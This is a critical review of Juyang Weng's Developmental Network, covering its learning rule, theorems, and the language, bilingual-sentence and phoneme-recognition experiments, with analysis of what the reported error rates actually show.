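# Juyang Weng's Developmental Network: experiments in language, speech and navigation

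## How the Developmental Network learns, and what Weng claims for it

The Developmental Network (DN) is an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units ("neurons") that pass numbers to one another. Juyang Weng, a computer scientist, designed it to learn any task from raw sensory input and a teacher's guidance. Most neural networks today learn by error backpropagation, in which the training program measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a large stored set of examples. The DN instead takes in data one moment at a time, changes the few neurons that respond, and then discards the data.

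Weng was on the faculty of Michigan State University from 1992 to 2021. He explains the motive for the work on a Michigan State research page, *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that abilities such as vision and speech have proved too messy to program by hand, yet infants acquire them with a genome that was fixed before anyone knew what tasks they would face. He concludes that the programmer should also write the learning program without knowing the tasks. He also wants the teacher to work only through the machine's sensors and effectors (its motors, or muscles), with the "skull" closed, because a teacher who wires up the parts inside is doing some of the machine's learning for it.

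### One time step in DN-1

The network has three zones. X holds the sensory input, such as the pixels of a camera image. Z holds actions, or concepts such as "turning left" or the meaning of a sentence so far. Y, between them, holds the hidden neurons. A teacher may set the patterns in X and Z but never those in Y. When nobody sets Z, the network fills it with its own prediction, which drives the motors.

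In DN-1, the first version, a step starts from the two patterns now present, $z$ in Z and $x$ in X. Each Y neuron, numbered $j$, carries a stored pair of its own, $t_j$ and $b_j$, and scores how well the two pairs agree. Weng (2018), in *A Model for Auto-Programming for General Purposes*, uses this score:

$$f_j = \frac{t_j \cdot z}{\|t_j\|\,\|z\|} + \frac{b_j \cdot x}{\|b_j\|\,\|x\|}$$

Each term is an inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) divided by the lengths of both lists. Because of the division only the direction of a pattern counts, so a dim picture and a bright picture of the same scene score alike. Each term reaches 1 when the stored and the present pattern point the same way, which makes 2 a perfect match. Then the neurons compete, and only the best one fires:

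$$y_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_j \text{ is the largest of } f_1, \dots, f_n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

There is also a looser rule, top-k competition, in which the k best neurons fire.

The winning neuron then moves its weights toward the pattern it matched. If it is firing for the nth time, its new weights are (n − 1)/n of the old ones plus 1/n of the present pattern, so they are the average of all the patterns it has won on. The losing neurons keep their weights, which preserves old memories as new ones form. On the next update, the firing neuron switches on whichever Z neurons a teacher has previously made fire right after it, and it predicts the next X by the same kind of link. The prediction of X is the weaker of the two, but Weng concedes that it need not be perfect, since states exist to get the actions right rather than to predict the input.

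If the best match is poor, the network recruits an unused neuron and copies the current pair into it. In *Why Have We Passed “Neural Networks Do Not Abstract Well”?*, Weng (2011) scales the match to a maximum of 1 and counts any score below 0.9999 as poor, so the network treats anything short of a near-exact repeat as new until it runs out of spare neurons.

### A lamp with one button

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and, for each pair of state and input, a rule called a transition that gives the next state. For example, a lamp with a single button has the states off and on and the inputs wait and press. Pressing flips the lamp's state, and waiting leaves it unchanged. Suppose off is coded as (1, 0) and on as (0, 1) in Z, and wait as (1, 0) and press as (0, 1) in X.

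A teacher shows the four transitions once each. Neuron 1 stores the first pair, off and wait. When off and press arrive, neuron 1 matches the state but not the input and scores 1 out of 2, so the network recruits neuron 2. After all four showings, the network has four neurons, each linked to its next state. The network is then frozen, so that it still responds but no longer changes its weights. With the lamp in the off state, it receives a noisy press, (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1).

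| Neuron | Stored state | Stored input | Next state | Match with off and the noisy press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | wait | off | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| 2 | off | press | on | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
| 3 | on | wait | on | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| 4 | on | press | off | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |

Neuron 2 wins and the lamp goes on, as it should, but the margin is thin. If the noise had turned the press into (0.8, 0.6), neuron 1 would have won by 1.8 to 1.6 and the lamp would have stayed off. Weng calls the method nearest-neighbor matching, which is a fair description, since the network finds the stored case most like the present one and repeats what followed it.

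Freezing matters here because this input would change a network that was still learning. If the network had spare neurons, it would reject a score of 1.8 out of 2 (0.9 on the 2011 scale) and recruit a fifth neuron, which would have no next state until a teacher supplied one. If it had no spare neurons, neuron 2 would win and its stored press would shift from (0, 1) to the average of the two presses, (0.3, 0.9).

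Weng's worked example is an automaton that evaluates logical expressions such as "true and false and true and true". It has six states and three inputs, so 18 transitions are possible. That expression has seven symbols but needs only five neurons, because its last two transitions repeat earlier ones.

### The three theorems and what they leave out

Weng has proved three results about DN-1, and in 2011 he restated them informally:

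1. Given enough neurons, DN-1 learns any finite automaton without error from one showing of each transition. It needs one Y neuron and two network updates per transition.
2. If the network then freezes, its responses to further inputs are the maximum-likelihood ones, given what it has learned.
3. If it has run out of spare neurons and goes on learning, its responses are still the maximum-likelihood ones, given its limited neurons and its experience so far.

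Maximum likelihood is a standard statistical criterion that selects, from the available settings, the one that makes the observed data most probable. That setting can still be wrong. The optimum also holds only within limits set outside the criterion, which Weng (2022), in *An Algorithmic Theory for Conscious Learning*, lists as the restrictions of the learning framework, the learner's experience and its computing resources. In 2018 Weng acknowledged that the choice of k, the size of the network and the order of teaching can each leave the network in a poor solution.

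The error-free theorem bears most directly on the experiments, but it covers only the transitions that a teacher has shown. Suppose the teacher of the lamp network leaves out the fourth transition, so that nobody ever presses the button while the lamp is on. If the network is then frozen and tested on that case, neuron 2 (off, press) matches the input and neuron 3 (on, wait) matches the state, so each scores 1. Whichever wins the tie, the network answers "on" when the right answer is "off". This error is consistent with the theorem, even though the network has learned the other three transitions perfectly.

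DN-1 does handle new sequences of old transitions without further teaching. With its four neurons, it can follow any string of waits and presses, however long. In one of Weng's examples, a single state stands for both "kitten" and "young cat". Once a teacher has taught the network to reach that state after either phrase and has shown it "looks" after "kitten", the network can handle "young cat looks" without having been trained on it. Weng counts this as abstraction and denies that it is rote learning. This is generalization, but the teacher did the hard part by giving the two phrases the same pattern in Z.

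The design should therefore produce a perfect score on taught material. Weng states that, with enough neurons, the network makes no errors in "resubstitution", a test on the same data it learned from. Such a test can show little more than that the program works as designed and had enough neurons.

Weng has made a similar point against other people's networks. His *Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning* (2024) attacks researchers who train many networks and report the luckiest. It describes a simple nearest-neighbor classifier that reaches zero error on any validation set (the data used to choose among networks), and Weng expects that classifier to generalize badly. DN-1, unlike that classifier, has states, but zero error on stored cases is weak evidence for either.

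### DN-2 and DN-3

Weng, Zheng and Wu (2022) write in *Developmental Network Two, Its Optimality, and Emergent Turing Machines*, the text of a patent application, that because DN-1 needs near-exact matches, it requires "exhaustive teaching" of input and output patterns and is poor at applying what it has learned to similar settings. A camera image of 640 by 480 pixels with ten levels per pixel can take 10^307,200 forms, so a walk down a sidewalk is very unlikely to produce the same one twice.

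DN-2 replaces exact matching with a search for features that stay useful from one scene to the next. In DN-1, every Y neuron takes input from X and Z. DN-2 has seven types of neuron, each named by three digits that show whether it takes input from X, Y and Z, in that order, so DN-1's neurons are all type 101. A type 100 neuron takes input only from the image, while a type 111 neuron also takes input from other hidden neurons and the current action. Because Y neurons can now take input from one another, they can form a hierarchy of features without a designer specifying it.

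DN-1 and DN-2 also differ in how neurons compete to fire. In DN-1 the designer divides the hidden neurons into areas, and the top k in each area fire. In DN-2 each neuron has its own set of competitors, which the program chooses from a record of which neurons tend to fire when that neuron does not. The neuron fires if it ranks among the top k of that set, so several neurons can fire at once, each for a different feature.

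DN-2 also trims unstable connections. For each connection, the program keeps a running average of the gap between the stored weight and the incoming signal, and compares it with the average gap over all the neuron's connections. If the gap is below a lower threshold relative to that average, the connection keeps its full strength. Above an upper threshold it drops to zero, and in between it is weakened. Weng and colleagues illustrate this with shadows on a path. A neuron that learns when to steer away from the left edge of the road will at first also connect to shadow edges. The road edge is there every time the neuron fires, while the shadows keep changing shape, so the program cuts the shadow connections and keeps the others.

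The proofs for DN-1 do not carry over to DN-2, because they assume only type 101 neurons and a single winner, and DN-2 meets neither assumption. DN-2's own theorem is a maximum-likelihood result, conditional on incremental learning, a closed skull and limited resources. The resources include hand-picked settings: the schedule for adding neurons, the value of k, the limits on connections and the maximum number of neurons.

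Weng has since described a third version, DN-3, whose entire brain grows from a single cell, according to his research page at Michigan State University. It dates from June 2022 and came with theory but no new experiments. The 2022 paper on conscious learning, a scheme in which the machine imitates demonstrations so that no teacher has to move its motors, builds on DN-2 and does not cover experiments. Weng's May 2025 CV lists journal papers from 2024 on machine thinking and on foveation (vision that is sharpest at the center of gaze), but no listed title mentions a version after DN-3.

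### The general-purpose claim

Weng (2020), in *Conscious Intelligence Requires Lifelong Autonomous Programming For General Purposes*, writes that "a single type of network" has learned general-purpose vision, hearing and natural language, and that this "seems the first time". The claim is based on the experiments with campus navigation, speech sounds, and English and French sentences.

The experiments used one type of learning system, but each system learned only one of the three problems, and the one for audition had different "innate" parameters from the one for vision. In his 2025 CV, Weng still lists using language contexts to guide vision as a goal for future experiments.

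Weng also makes a theoretical argument for the network's generality, based on Turing machines. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, has a controller that reads symbols from a tape. Each of the controller's rules turns a state and a symbol into a new state, a symbol to write and a move along the tape. A universal Turing machine reads both a program and its data from the tape and runs the program, which makes it a model of the general-purpose computer. Weng (2015) acknowledges in *Brains as Naturally Emerging Turing Machines* that a finite automaton is not general-purpose by itself, but the controller of any Turing machine is equivalent to one. This is because the new state, the written symbol and the move can be combined into one enlarged state, so that each rule turns a state and an input into a next state, as in the lamp example. Since DN-1 can learn any finite automaton,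 it can learn the controller of a universal Turing machine, with the physical world taking the place of the tape.

This is correct, but it has the same limit as the error-free theorem, because somebody has to show the network every transition of the universal machine. The property is also easy to achieve, since an ordinary lookup table can hold the same controller. Weng's proof sketch even describes the mechanism as table lookup. Storing such a controller is no evidence that the network learns quickly or well from a camera or a microphone.

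The case therefore rests on the experiments, and these are the findings that would support it:

1. The same network handles different tasks without redesign. Some settings have to change with the sensor, but the more a designer tunes for each task, the more of the solution comes from the designer. Weng sets a high bar here himself, requiring patterns from real sensors and effectors "without using any task-specific encoding".
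2. The network succeeds on untaught material, such as transitions, recordings or places that no teacher has shown it.
3. The tests are large and varied enough that storing every case would not get the network through, and that an error rate means something.
4. Rival methods get the same data and comparable effort from the experimenters. A plain nearest-neighbor classifier belongs among the rivals, given how close DN-1 is to one.
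5. Researchers outside Weng's group repeat the results.

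## Learning sentences in English and French

Two experiments tested the network on written sentences. Kajal Miyan, a master's student of Weng's, ran the smaller one in English only. Juan Castro-Garcia and Weng later taught a network English and French together.

### Miyan's 308 sentences

Miyan (2011), in *WWN*, used a Where-What Network, which is a form of the DN. In this experiment, its Z zone had two parts. One held the words read so far, and the other held the current word's appearance (title, bold, italic or plain). The training set had 308 short sentences with 892 distinct words, some of which Miyan sorted into 20 classes, such as birds and fruits.

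Miyan gave the network each word as a code, a fixed pattern of ones and zeros in X, rather than as an image of text. In the simplest code, every word has its own input neuron, so X needs 892 neurons and two different words have a match of 0. Miyan also tried codes that switch on two neurons out of 44, three out of 20, or four out of 15. Fifteen neurons are enough because there are 1,365 ways to choose four of them. The compact codes save memory but leave less room for noise, because different words can share neurons. Two words that share three of their four neurons have a match of 0.75.

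The network receives one word at a time and should output the sentence so far. For "Baby likes to eat apple", it should produce "Baby", then "Baby-likes", then "Baby-likes-to", and so on to the full sentence. A full stop resets Z. Each partial sentence is a state, so a new sentence that starts with the same words as an earlier one needs new states only from the first word that differs. There are 1,631 states in total.

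After two passes through the sentences, the network repeated all of them without error. This was a re-substitution test, and the theorem on taught transitions predicts the result as long as there are enough neurons, which there were. Each partial sentence can be reached only by adding its last word to the partial sentence before it, so 1,631 states mean 1,631 transitions (more if the same words recur in a different font). Miyan's hidden zone measured 1,631 by 4, which is enough for all of them.

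The network did better with the text features than without them. In Miyan's examples, "eat" is bold in the sentence about the baby and italic in a sentence about a bird, so the font alone is enough to tell which sentence the word belongs to.

### The "is-a" tests

Repeating a sentence doesn't require understanding it, so Miyan also wanted the network to produce sentences it had not been taught. In one test, the network trains on sentences including "Cuckoo is a bird", "Sparrow is a bird" and "Sparrow fly", then correctly handles the new sentence "Cuckoo fly".

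The network makes the inference through word classes. Miyan fed in each word together with its class, so "Sparrow" and "Bird" fire at the same time. When the teacher then presents "fly", the network learns two outputs at once, "Sparrow-fly" and "Bird-fly". When "Cuckoo" comes in later, "Bird" fires with it, and at "fly" the network follows the path it learned with "Sparrow". But the test input includes "fly", so the network only had to accept the word and did not have to work out that cuckoos fly.

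A second test required answers that the network had not been taught. Miyan divided the birds into two classes, "strongwingedbird" (sparrow, cuckoo) and "weakwingedbird" (kiwi, ostrich), and taught the network "Sparrow flies yes" and "Kiwi flies no". The network then received "Cuckoo flies" and "Ostrich flies" with the last word left blank. It filled in "yes" and "no", and reached a perfect score after three passes, although Miyan does not say how many sentences were tested.

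However, the teacher had done most of the reasoning by choosing the classes. The two classes divide the birds exactly as the answers do, so the class alone determines the answer. If the teacher had put all four species in a single class of birds, the sparrow's "yes" and the kiwi's "no" would have been attached to the same class, and the network could have given either answer for the ostrich. Miyan wrote the sentences for these tests to include the needed relations, and taught relations in both directions, such as that an apple is a type of fruit and that a fruit can be of type apple.

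Word classes reduce the amount of teaching needed. If a sentence has n slots and each can hold any of m words from a class, one taught pattern covers mⁿ sentences, so three slots with five words each give 125. Some of these may be false, and the network cannot identify which. Miyan concedes that the new sentences "might or might not be logically correct".

The experiments do not seem to support Miyan's claim that the network displays "the linguistic abilities of a 5-6 year old child". Miyan did not compare the network with children or give it a test designed for them. A five-year-old asks questions, follows a story and talks about things that nobody has sorted into classes beforehand. Elsewhere, though, Miyan describes the experiments as limited in size and the network as far from its potential in "richness, complexity and scale".

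### One meaning for two languages

Castro-Garcia and Weng published the bilingual experiment in 2019, and Weng summarized it a year later. The network learned 1,862 English and French sentences from a Collins grammar of French. The sentences contain 2,338 distinct words, counting "The" and "the" as two. Each word enters X as a 12-bit code, which allows for 2¹² = 4,096 words.

The Z zone has 21 neurons. Three of them stand for the language: English, French, or neutral for items such as names and numbers. The other 18 stand for the meaning of the sentence so far, and exactly five of them fire at a time. That makes

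$$\binom{18}{5} = 8{,}568$$

possible meaning patterns, of which the sentences used 6,638. An English and a French phrase with the same meaning get the same pattern.

One of Weng's sentence pairs is "Christine used to wait for me every evening at the exit" and "Christine m'attendait tous les soirs à la sortie". The path below illustrates the scheme. The letters A to D label meaning patterns and do not follow Weng's numbering.

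| English words | French words | Shared meaning state on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Christine | Christine | A: Christine |
| used, to, wait, for, me | m'attendait | B: Christine used to wait for me |
| every, evening | tous, les, soirs | C: the same, every evening |
| at, the, exit | à, la, sortie | D: the same, at the exit |

"Christine" is a name, so the language neurons start at neutral, and the next word settles the language. The English sentence then takes five words to get from A to B, passing through partial meanings such as "Christine used to", while the French sentence takes one. At B the five meaning neurons are the same for both sentences and only the language neuron differs. The sentences then take different steps again before reaching the same meaning at C, and later at D.

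As with "kitten" and "young cat", the teacher supplies the shared state, and here that state is the translation.

Combining 6,638 meanings with 3 languages gives 19,914 possible states. A full transition table, with a row for each state and a column for each of the 2,338 words, would have 46,558,932 entries. The network encountered only 10,202 of them, about 0.022%. Weng presents this as a strength, because the network stores only the transitions it has encountered. This is an advantage over writing out the full table, but any ordinary program can also store a sparse table as a list of the entries in use.

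### What the error rates measure

Without noise, the network made no errors if it had enough hidden neurons. Weng's account describes no test on sentences the network had not been taught. A list of the 10,202 transitions would also score perfectly on the taught sentences.

Weng also tested the network with Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) added to the bits of the word codes. When the signal made up 60% of the power of the noisy input, the network got about 98% of the states right. At 90% it made no errors. If errors were independent, a 98% rate per word would mean getting every state right in an eleven-word sentence, such as the English one about Christine, only about 80% of the time.

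An exact lookup table would fail this test, but a plain nearest-neighbor search of the list would tolerate noise much as the network does. The state also helps a great deal, because it usually leaves very few words to choose from. Training produced 8,333 distinct patterns in Z and 10,202 transitions out of them, an average of about 1.2 taught next words per state, so the network can often recover the right word from a badly damaged code.

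The Gaussian noise on the 12-bit codes is also unlike the variation in real language, such as misspellings, synonyms and unusual word order. The misspelling "evning", for example, would either have no code or get a new one that need not resemble the code for "evening".

Weng's account doesn't include a test with a sentence that switches languages halfway, such as "Christine m'attendait every evening". This would have been an easy way to check whether the network uses the meanings the two languages share. After the first two words, the network is in state B with the French neuron on, but the teacher has shown it "every" only from B with the English neuron on. The Z patterns for B with French and B with English share five of their six firing neurons, so DN-1 would score the stored English transition 5/6 for the state and 1 for the word, or 1.83 out of 2. That transition would probably win and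 take the network to the right meaning.

### Are the words "grounded"?

Weng writes that the experiment assumes "grounded words are emergent patterns, not symbols". Miyan cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defines a symbol as grounded if the robot can pick out the category of things in its sensory and motor experience that the symbol refers to. By this standard the words in both experiments are ungrounded, because neither network had any experience of the things the words refer to, such as an apple, an exit or a person called Christine.

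The codes also do not meet Weng's demand for patterns from real sensors. Weng faults AlphaGo, the Go program, for receiving the board position as handcrafted symbols, but a 12-bit number for "sortie" is just as handcrafted. If the codes for "sortie" and "evening" were swapped before training, the network would, without noise, learn exactly as well. The codes are therefore arbitrary tokens, which is what people usually mean by symbols, even though they are written as rows of bits.

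Miyan treats the codes roughly as stand-ins for the output of an earlier visual stage, which would turn pictures of words into patterns, and explains that the thesis leaves out the visual input for simplicity. This is a reasonable way to study sequences on their own, but it doesn't demonstrate grounding. The patterns from a working visual stage would also vary with font, lighting and position, and neither experiment included such variation.

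### Earlier bilingual networks

Others had modeled language acquisition in a bilingual environment before Weng, who says his bilingual experiment "seems to be the first work" on the subject. Ping Li and Igor Farkas published a neural network model of a Chinese and English vocabulary in 2002. Liang addressed the subject in a 2004 conference abstract, *Bilingual Language Learning in Connectionist Networks*. Sternberg and Christiansen (2006), in *The Implications of Bilingulism and Multilingualism for Potential Evolved Language Mechanisms*, trained one recurrent network (which feeds its previous activity back in at each step) on two idealized grammars at the same time.

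The closest precedent, *A Recurrent Neural Network for Multiple Language Acquisition* (Hinaut, Twiefel and colleagues, 2015), also uses English and French. For each language, five people watched a video of simple actions and said how they would order a robot to do them. This gave 190 English and 190 French commands, such as "put the cross on the left side and after grasp the circle". The network was trained to identify which word names the action, which the object and which the place. It had 500 hidden units with fixed random connections, and training changed only the connections to the output.

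Hinaut and colleagues trained the network on nine tenths of the sentences, tested it on the remaining tenth, and rotated until every sentence had been tested. They counted a sentence as wrong if the network got even one role wrong. The error rate was 15.8% for French alone, 21.4% for English alone and 20.6% for the two together, so learning both languages at once added few errors.

These figures look worse than Weng's zero, but they are more informative because they measure performance on sentences outside the training set. They still somewhat overstate how well the network handles new sentences. Hinaut and colleagues replaced every noun and verb that needed a role with the same placeholder, which reduced the 380 commands to 195 distinct patterns, so some of the new sentences had the same pattern as a training sentence.

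Weng expects to be first because the DN learns from emergent patterns instead of fixed symbols. Since its words arrive as assigned codes, this does not set it apart from the earlier networks. Its combination of one-pass incremental learning with meaning states shared by two languages may be new, but that is a much narrower claim.

### Larger systems, and the objection to batch training

In 2025 Daniel Mitropolsky and Christos Papadimitriou reported a language-learning system built on NEMO, a simplified mathematical model of the brain. As in the DN, neurons compete to fire and learning happens without backpropagation. From a modest number of sentences paired with simulated sensory input, the system learns what words mean, which are nouns and which are verbs, and the word order of the language. It can then generate new sentences, which the bilingual DN experiment did not test. The sensory input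 is only simulated, but it gives the system more to learn from than the codes for the words.

Conventional language models are usually trained on far more text. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) simulate bilingual acquisition by training GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, on datasets of 100 million words. At eleven words a sentence, Weng's 1,862 sentences would come to about 20,000 words, roughly one five-thousandth of one such dataset. The largest current models handle text, speech and images in one network, and answer questions in many languages about sentences that are not in their training data.

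Weng would object to training a language model on a fixed body of text. Weng argues that an agent in the world cannot train on a stored batch of data, because the next image does not exist until the agent has acted. For example, a robot that turns left sees what is on the left. Weng made this argument about image collections and game programs such as AlphaGo, but it applies equally to language models.

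The objection is strong for a robot, and it is a good reason to want a network that learns as it goes. It is much weaker for these two experiments, because the sentences came from a prepared list and the next word didn't depend on the network's last answer. Castro-Garcia and Weng could have stored all 1,862 sentences, held back a tenth for testing, and trained a rival network on the rest in batches.

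## Recognizing speech sounds

In the sentence experiments, the network received words as codes. The input in the phoneme experiments started as recorded sound, which is much closer to the real sensor data that Weng asks for. A phoneme is one of the distinct sounds of a language, such as the /u:/ in "soon".

*Spatio–Temporal Multimodal Developmental Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2010) describes an earlier machine that learned to answer spoken questions such as "name?" and "size?" about objects rotating in front of a camera. Zhang and Weng finished that work by 2003, when Weng's robots, SAIL and Dav, ran on a different learning program. According to his research page at Michigan State University, the Developmental Networks date only from 2005.

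Wu, Zheng and Weng (2018) applied the DN to hearing in *Sensorimotor in Space and Time*. The patent application on DN-2 by Weng and colleagues describes the phoneme experiment in full.

### A simulated cochlea

The recordings have 44,100 samples per second. The program cuts them into frames of 40 milliseconds, each overlapping the next by 20, so a new frame of 1,764 samples arrives every 20 milliseconds. A simulated cochlea (the part of the inner ear that turns vibration into nerve signals) then reduces each frame to a matrix of 11 rows and 10 columns:

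$$M_{r,c} = \sum_{n=1}^{1764} s_n \,\sin\left(2\pi\left[\frac{n f_r}{44100} + \frac{c}{10}\right]\right)$$

Here $s_n$ is the nth sample of the frame, and $n/44100$ is its time in seconds. Row $r$ has frequency $f_r$. The frequencies double from row to row, from 20 Hz to 20,480 Hz, which is roughly the range of human hearing. Column $c$ has a starting phase of $c$ tenths of a cycle.

The formula multiplies the sound by a sine wave, point by point, and adds up the products. If the sound contains a tone of the same frequency as the sine wave and in step with it, the products are mostly positive and the sum is large. If the tone is half a cycle out of step, the sum is equally large but negative. The sums for the ten phases therefore show how strong each tone is and where it is in its cycle. Standard speech-processing methods discard the phase, but Weng and colleagues keep it because they think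 it matters for recognizing consonants.

Just 22 numbers determine the matrix's 110 entries, two for each row, because a sine wave of any phase is a mixture of a plain sine and a plain cosine. The second five columns are the first five with the sign reversed. Weng and colleagues next take the square root of every entry, but they do not explain what happens to the negative half.

The filters also leave wide gaps between their frequencies. Vowels differ mainly in their resonances between about 300 and 3,000 Hz, and only four of the eleven filters (320, 640, 1,280 and 2,560 Hz) fall in that range. Over 40 milliseconds, each filter responds strongly only to tones within about 25 Hz of its own frequency. A steady tone at 1,800 Hz would register in the filters on either side at about 1% of full strength, before the square root. The filter outputs may be enough to tell a few dozen recordings apart,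 but they describe speech only crudely.

The program adds a four-digit volume code to the matrix: 1000 for silence, 0100 for low, 0010 for medium and 0001 for high. The DN needs this code because its matching rule ignores a pattern's magnitude, so the faint background noise in a silent frame would otherwise count as much as a shouted vowel.

### How the network names a sound

The Z zone has three parts. The first has 46 neurons, for silence, the 44 phonemes and a "free" state, which means the network has not yet classified the input. The second tracks the stage within the sound, and the third holds the volume.

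For /u:/, for example, the first part of Z stays at "silence" during the opening silence. It changes to "free" when the vowel begins and stays there until the vowel ends. At the first silent frame after the vowel, it changes to "/u:/".

By that point the sound is over, and silence after /u:/ is much like silence after any other phoneme. The network, again acting as a finite automaton, receives silence as its input and therefore has to identify the phoneme from its own state, which is held in the stage zone. The zone's 800 neurons have no labels, because there are too many stages to name by hand. Their firing patterns arise from the hidden neurons' firing in the previous frame, and these patterns have to differ enough between phonemes for the last pattern to lead to the right name.

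In the first of two training steps, the network heard random frames at different volumes, including silence, and mostly grew type 100 neurons, which learned to tell the volumes apart. In the second, it heard the 44 phonemes, each with half a second of silence before and after, while a teacher supplied the labels, and it mostly grew type 101 neurons. In the tests, the teacher set the state for the first frame only. After that, the network used the states it produced itself, so an early mistake could make later answers wrong.

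### DN-1 against DN-2

Weng and colleagues gave both versions of the network one re-substitution test and three partially disjoint tests, in which new recordings replaced half of the phonemes. DN-1 grew 1,400 hidden neurons and DN-2 grew 1,300.

| Test | DN-1 error | DN-2 error |
|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | 1.96% | 0.0% |
| Half new, first test | 10.62% | 1.53% |
| Half new, second test | 6.56% | 2.25% |
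| Half new, third test | 4.53% | 1.68% |
| Average of all four | 5.92% | 1.37% |
| Average of the three half-new tests | 7.24% | 1.82% |

Averaged over all four tests, the published results show about 77% fewer errors for DN-2 than for DN-1. But one of those tests used the training recordings, on which the error rate should be near zero by design. DN-1's error rate of 1.96% on that test suggests that it had run short of neurons.

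Even the tests in which half the recordings were new understate the networks' errors on new recordings. If each network did as well on the familiar half as on the training recordings, DN-1's error rate on the new half averaged about 12.5% and DN-2's about 3.6%. DN-2 still made far fewer errors, although it had fewer neurons.

Weng and colleagues credit this mainly to the different types of neuron. Ten neurons of one type with a single winner can represent ten situations, but splitting them into two types of five, with one winner per type, lets them represent 5 × 5 = 25. The explanation is plausible, but DN-2 also differs from DN-1 in how neurons compete and how it trims connections, and the experiment did not test these changes separately. It also compared DN-2 only with Weng's own earlier network, not with a plain nearest-neighbor classifier.

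### What counts as an error?

An error rate of 1.53% is hard to reconcile with a test of 44 phonemes, because one wrong phoneme would give a rate of 2.27%. The errors must have been counted in a smaller unit, most likely the frame. Weng and colleagues do not specify the unit or the number of speakers.

If accuracy is scored per frame, most of the score has little to do with recognizing phonemes. Each phoneme comes with a second of silence, or about 50 frames, while a phoneme lasting 400 milliseconds, for example, would take up 20. A program that could only tell sound from silence would answer "silence" and "free" at the right times, and would make errors only where the network has to name the phoneme.

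How often that happens depends on how long the name has to stay on, which the written account also doesn't specify. If the name is needed for just one frame, the program that recognizes no phonemes would be wrong on 1 frame in 70, or 1.4%, which is better than DN-2's average on the half-new tests. If it is needed for the whole closing half-second, that program would be wrong on 25 frames in 70, or 36%, and DN-2's result would be impressive. Counting how many of the 44 phonemes each network named correctly would have settled this.

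Some of DN-2's lead may well come from distinguishing silent frames from phoneme frames. Weng and colleagues observe that its type 100 neurons help with this because they have learned about volume.

The experiment used isolated phonemes, all recorded in the same environment. It did not test words, continuous speech or a standard speech benchmark. Continuous speech would be a problem for the labeling scheme. In "soon", for example, the /u:/ runs straight into the /n/, so the silent frame that prompts the network to name the vowel never comes. Neighboring sounds also change one another in continuous speech.

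Xiang Wu and Weng returned to phoneme recognition in *Neuron-Wise Inhibition Zones and Auditory Experiments* (2019), testing DN-2 in various settings. But in the most informative follow-up, the network also learned to speak.

### Learning to speak and recognize together

*Robot that Concurrently Learns Recognition and Synthesis while Developing a Motor* (2023), a patent application on the DN, starts from the observation that a baby hears sounds and learns to produce them without its mother moving its vocal tract. The experiment replaces the vocal tract with a mathematical summary of sound that the program builds up from recordings.

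The method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The program uses it to reduce each 20-millisecond frame from 882 samples to 60 numbers. Reversing the calculation turns the 60 numbers back into a sound wave. These numbers act as the network's "muscles", with 128 Z neurons for the possible values of each. That takes 7,680 neurons, compared with 112,896 if the network produced every sample separately.

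While the network listens, the program feeds these 60 numbers into Z as the action that goes with the sound. This gives the network a detailed state at every frame without anyone writing labels for those states. The teacher names the phoneme only during its last two frames. This method addresses a weakness of the earlier setup, in which a person had to decide what the states should be.

The test used 20 phonemes (fifteen vowels and five consonants), all spoken by Xiang Wu. This time the three disjoint tests consisted entirely of new recordings. Each network ran once with the 60 numbers and once with only the phoneme labels.

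| Network | Training recordings | New recordings, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| DN-1, labels only | 2.02% | 26.34% |
| DN-1, with speech actions | 0.81% | 10.48% |
| DN-2, labels only | 1.21% | 10.35% |
| DN-2, with speech actions | 0.0% | 6.85% |

The speech actions clearly helped, cutting DN-1's errors on new recordings by more than half and DN-2's by about a third. This is better evidence than the first experiment's because only the supervision differed between the two conditions. DN-2's error rate was 6.85%, well above the 1.37% in the first experiment, even though it had fewer than half as many phonemes to recognize. The two rates are not directly comparable, since the frames, labels and training also differed, but completely new recordings are a harder test.

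Every error rate in the experiment matches, to within rounding, a whole number of mistakes out of 248 answers, which included silence, so the unit is again not the phoneme. The 6.85% rate is 17 mistakes. If the scored answers were for the frames that carried labels in training, 40 of them were phonemes (two for each of the 20 phonemes) and 208 were silence. The error rate on phonemes could then be anywhere from 0%, if all 17 mistakes were on silence, to 42.5%, if all were on phonemes. DN-1 with labels only made at least 63 mistakes in each test, so on the same assumption many of them must have been on silence.

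Fifteen graduate students also judged the network's speech. They first learned Wu's original recordings until they could identify all 20, and then listened to the network's versions. They made 27 mistakes in 300 judgments, or 9%, mostly on consonants. DN-2 misidentified one of its 20 sounds. The patent application does not claim that the network beat the students, which would be an unfair comparison because only the network had spent its whole existence on this task.

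The listening test shows that the sounds were recognizable, but the network made them while hearing the training recordings again. It was repeating familiar sounds in one person's voice and did not have to choose what to say or join phonemes into a word. Phonemes without silence between them were left for future work.

### Words, phrases and a child's daily speech

Wang, Shan and Xin (2018), in *Brain-like emergent auditory learning*, extended a form of the DN beyond single phonemes to English words and phrases. They added a layer to combine the context of speech over time, and report significantly better recognition than earlier publications. Instead of Weng's simulated cochlea, they used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard summary of a sound's strength at different pitches that discards the phase information Weng wants to keep.

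This paper is the closest to outside support for the DN in speech, although its authors may not be entirely independent of Weng. His CV lists a 2018 paper on a different subject with a "D. Wang", who is probably Dongshu Wang, the first author of the speech paper. The speech paper also adds a new layer and new input features to the DN, so it does not replicate the phoneme experiment.

*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, shows how much a machine can learn without a teacher naming the sounds. The researchers recorded young children's homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over much of the children's first 1,000 days. This produced about 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech for each of the eight children in the analysis. By comparison, 44 phonemes of 400 milliseconds each, with their silences, last about one minute.

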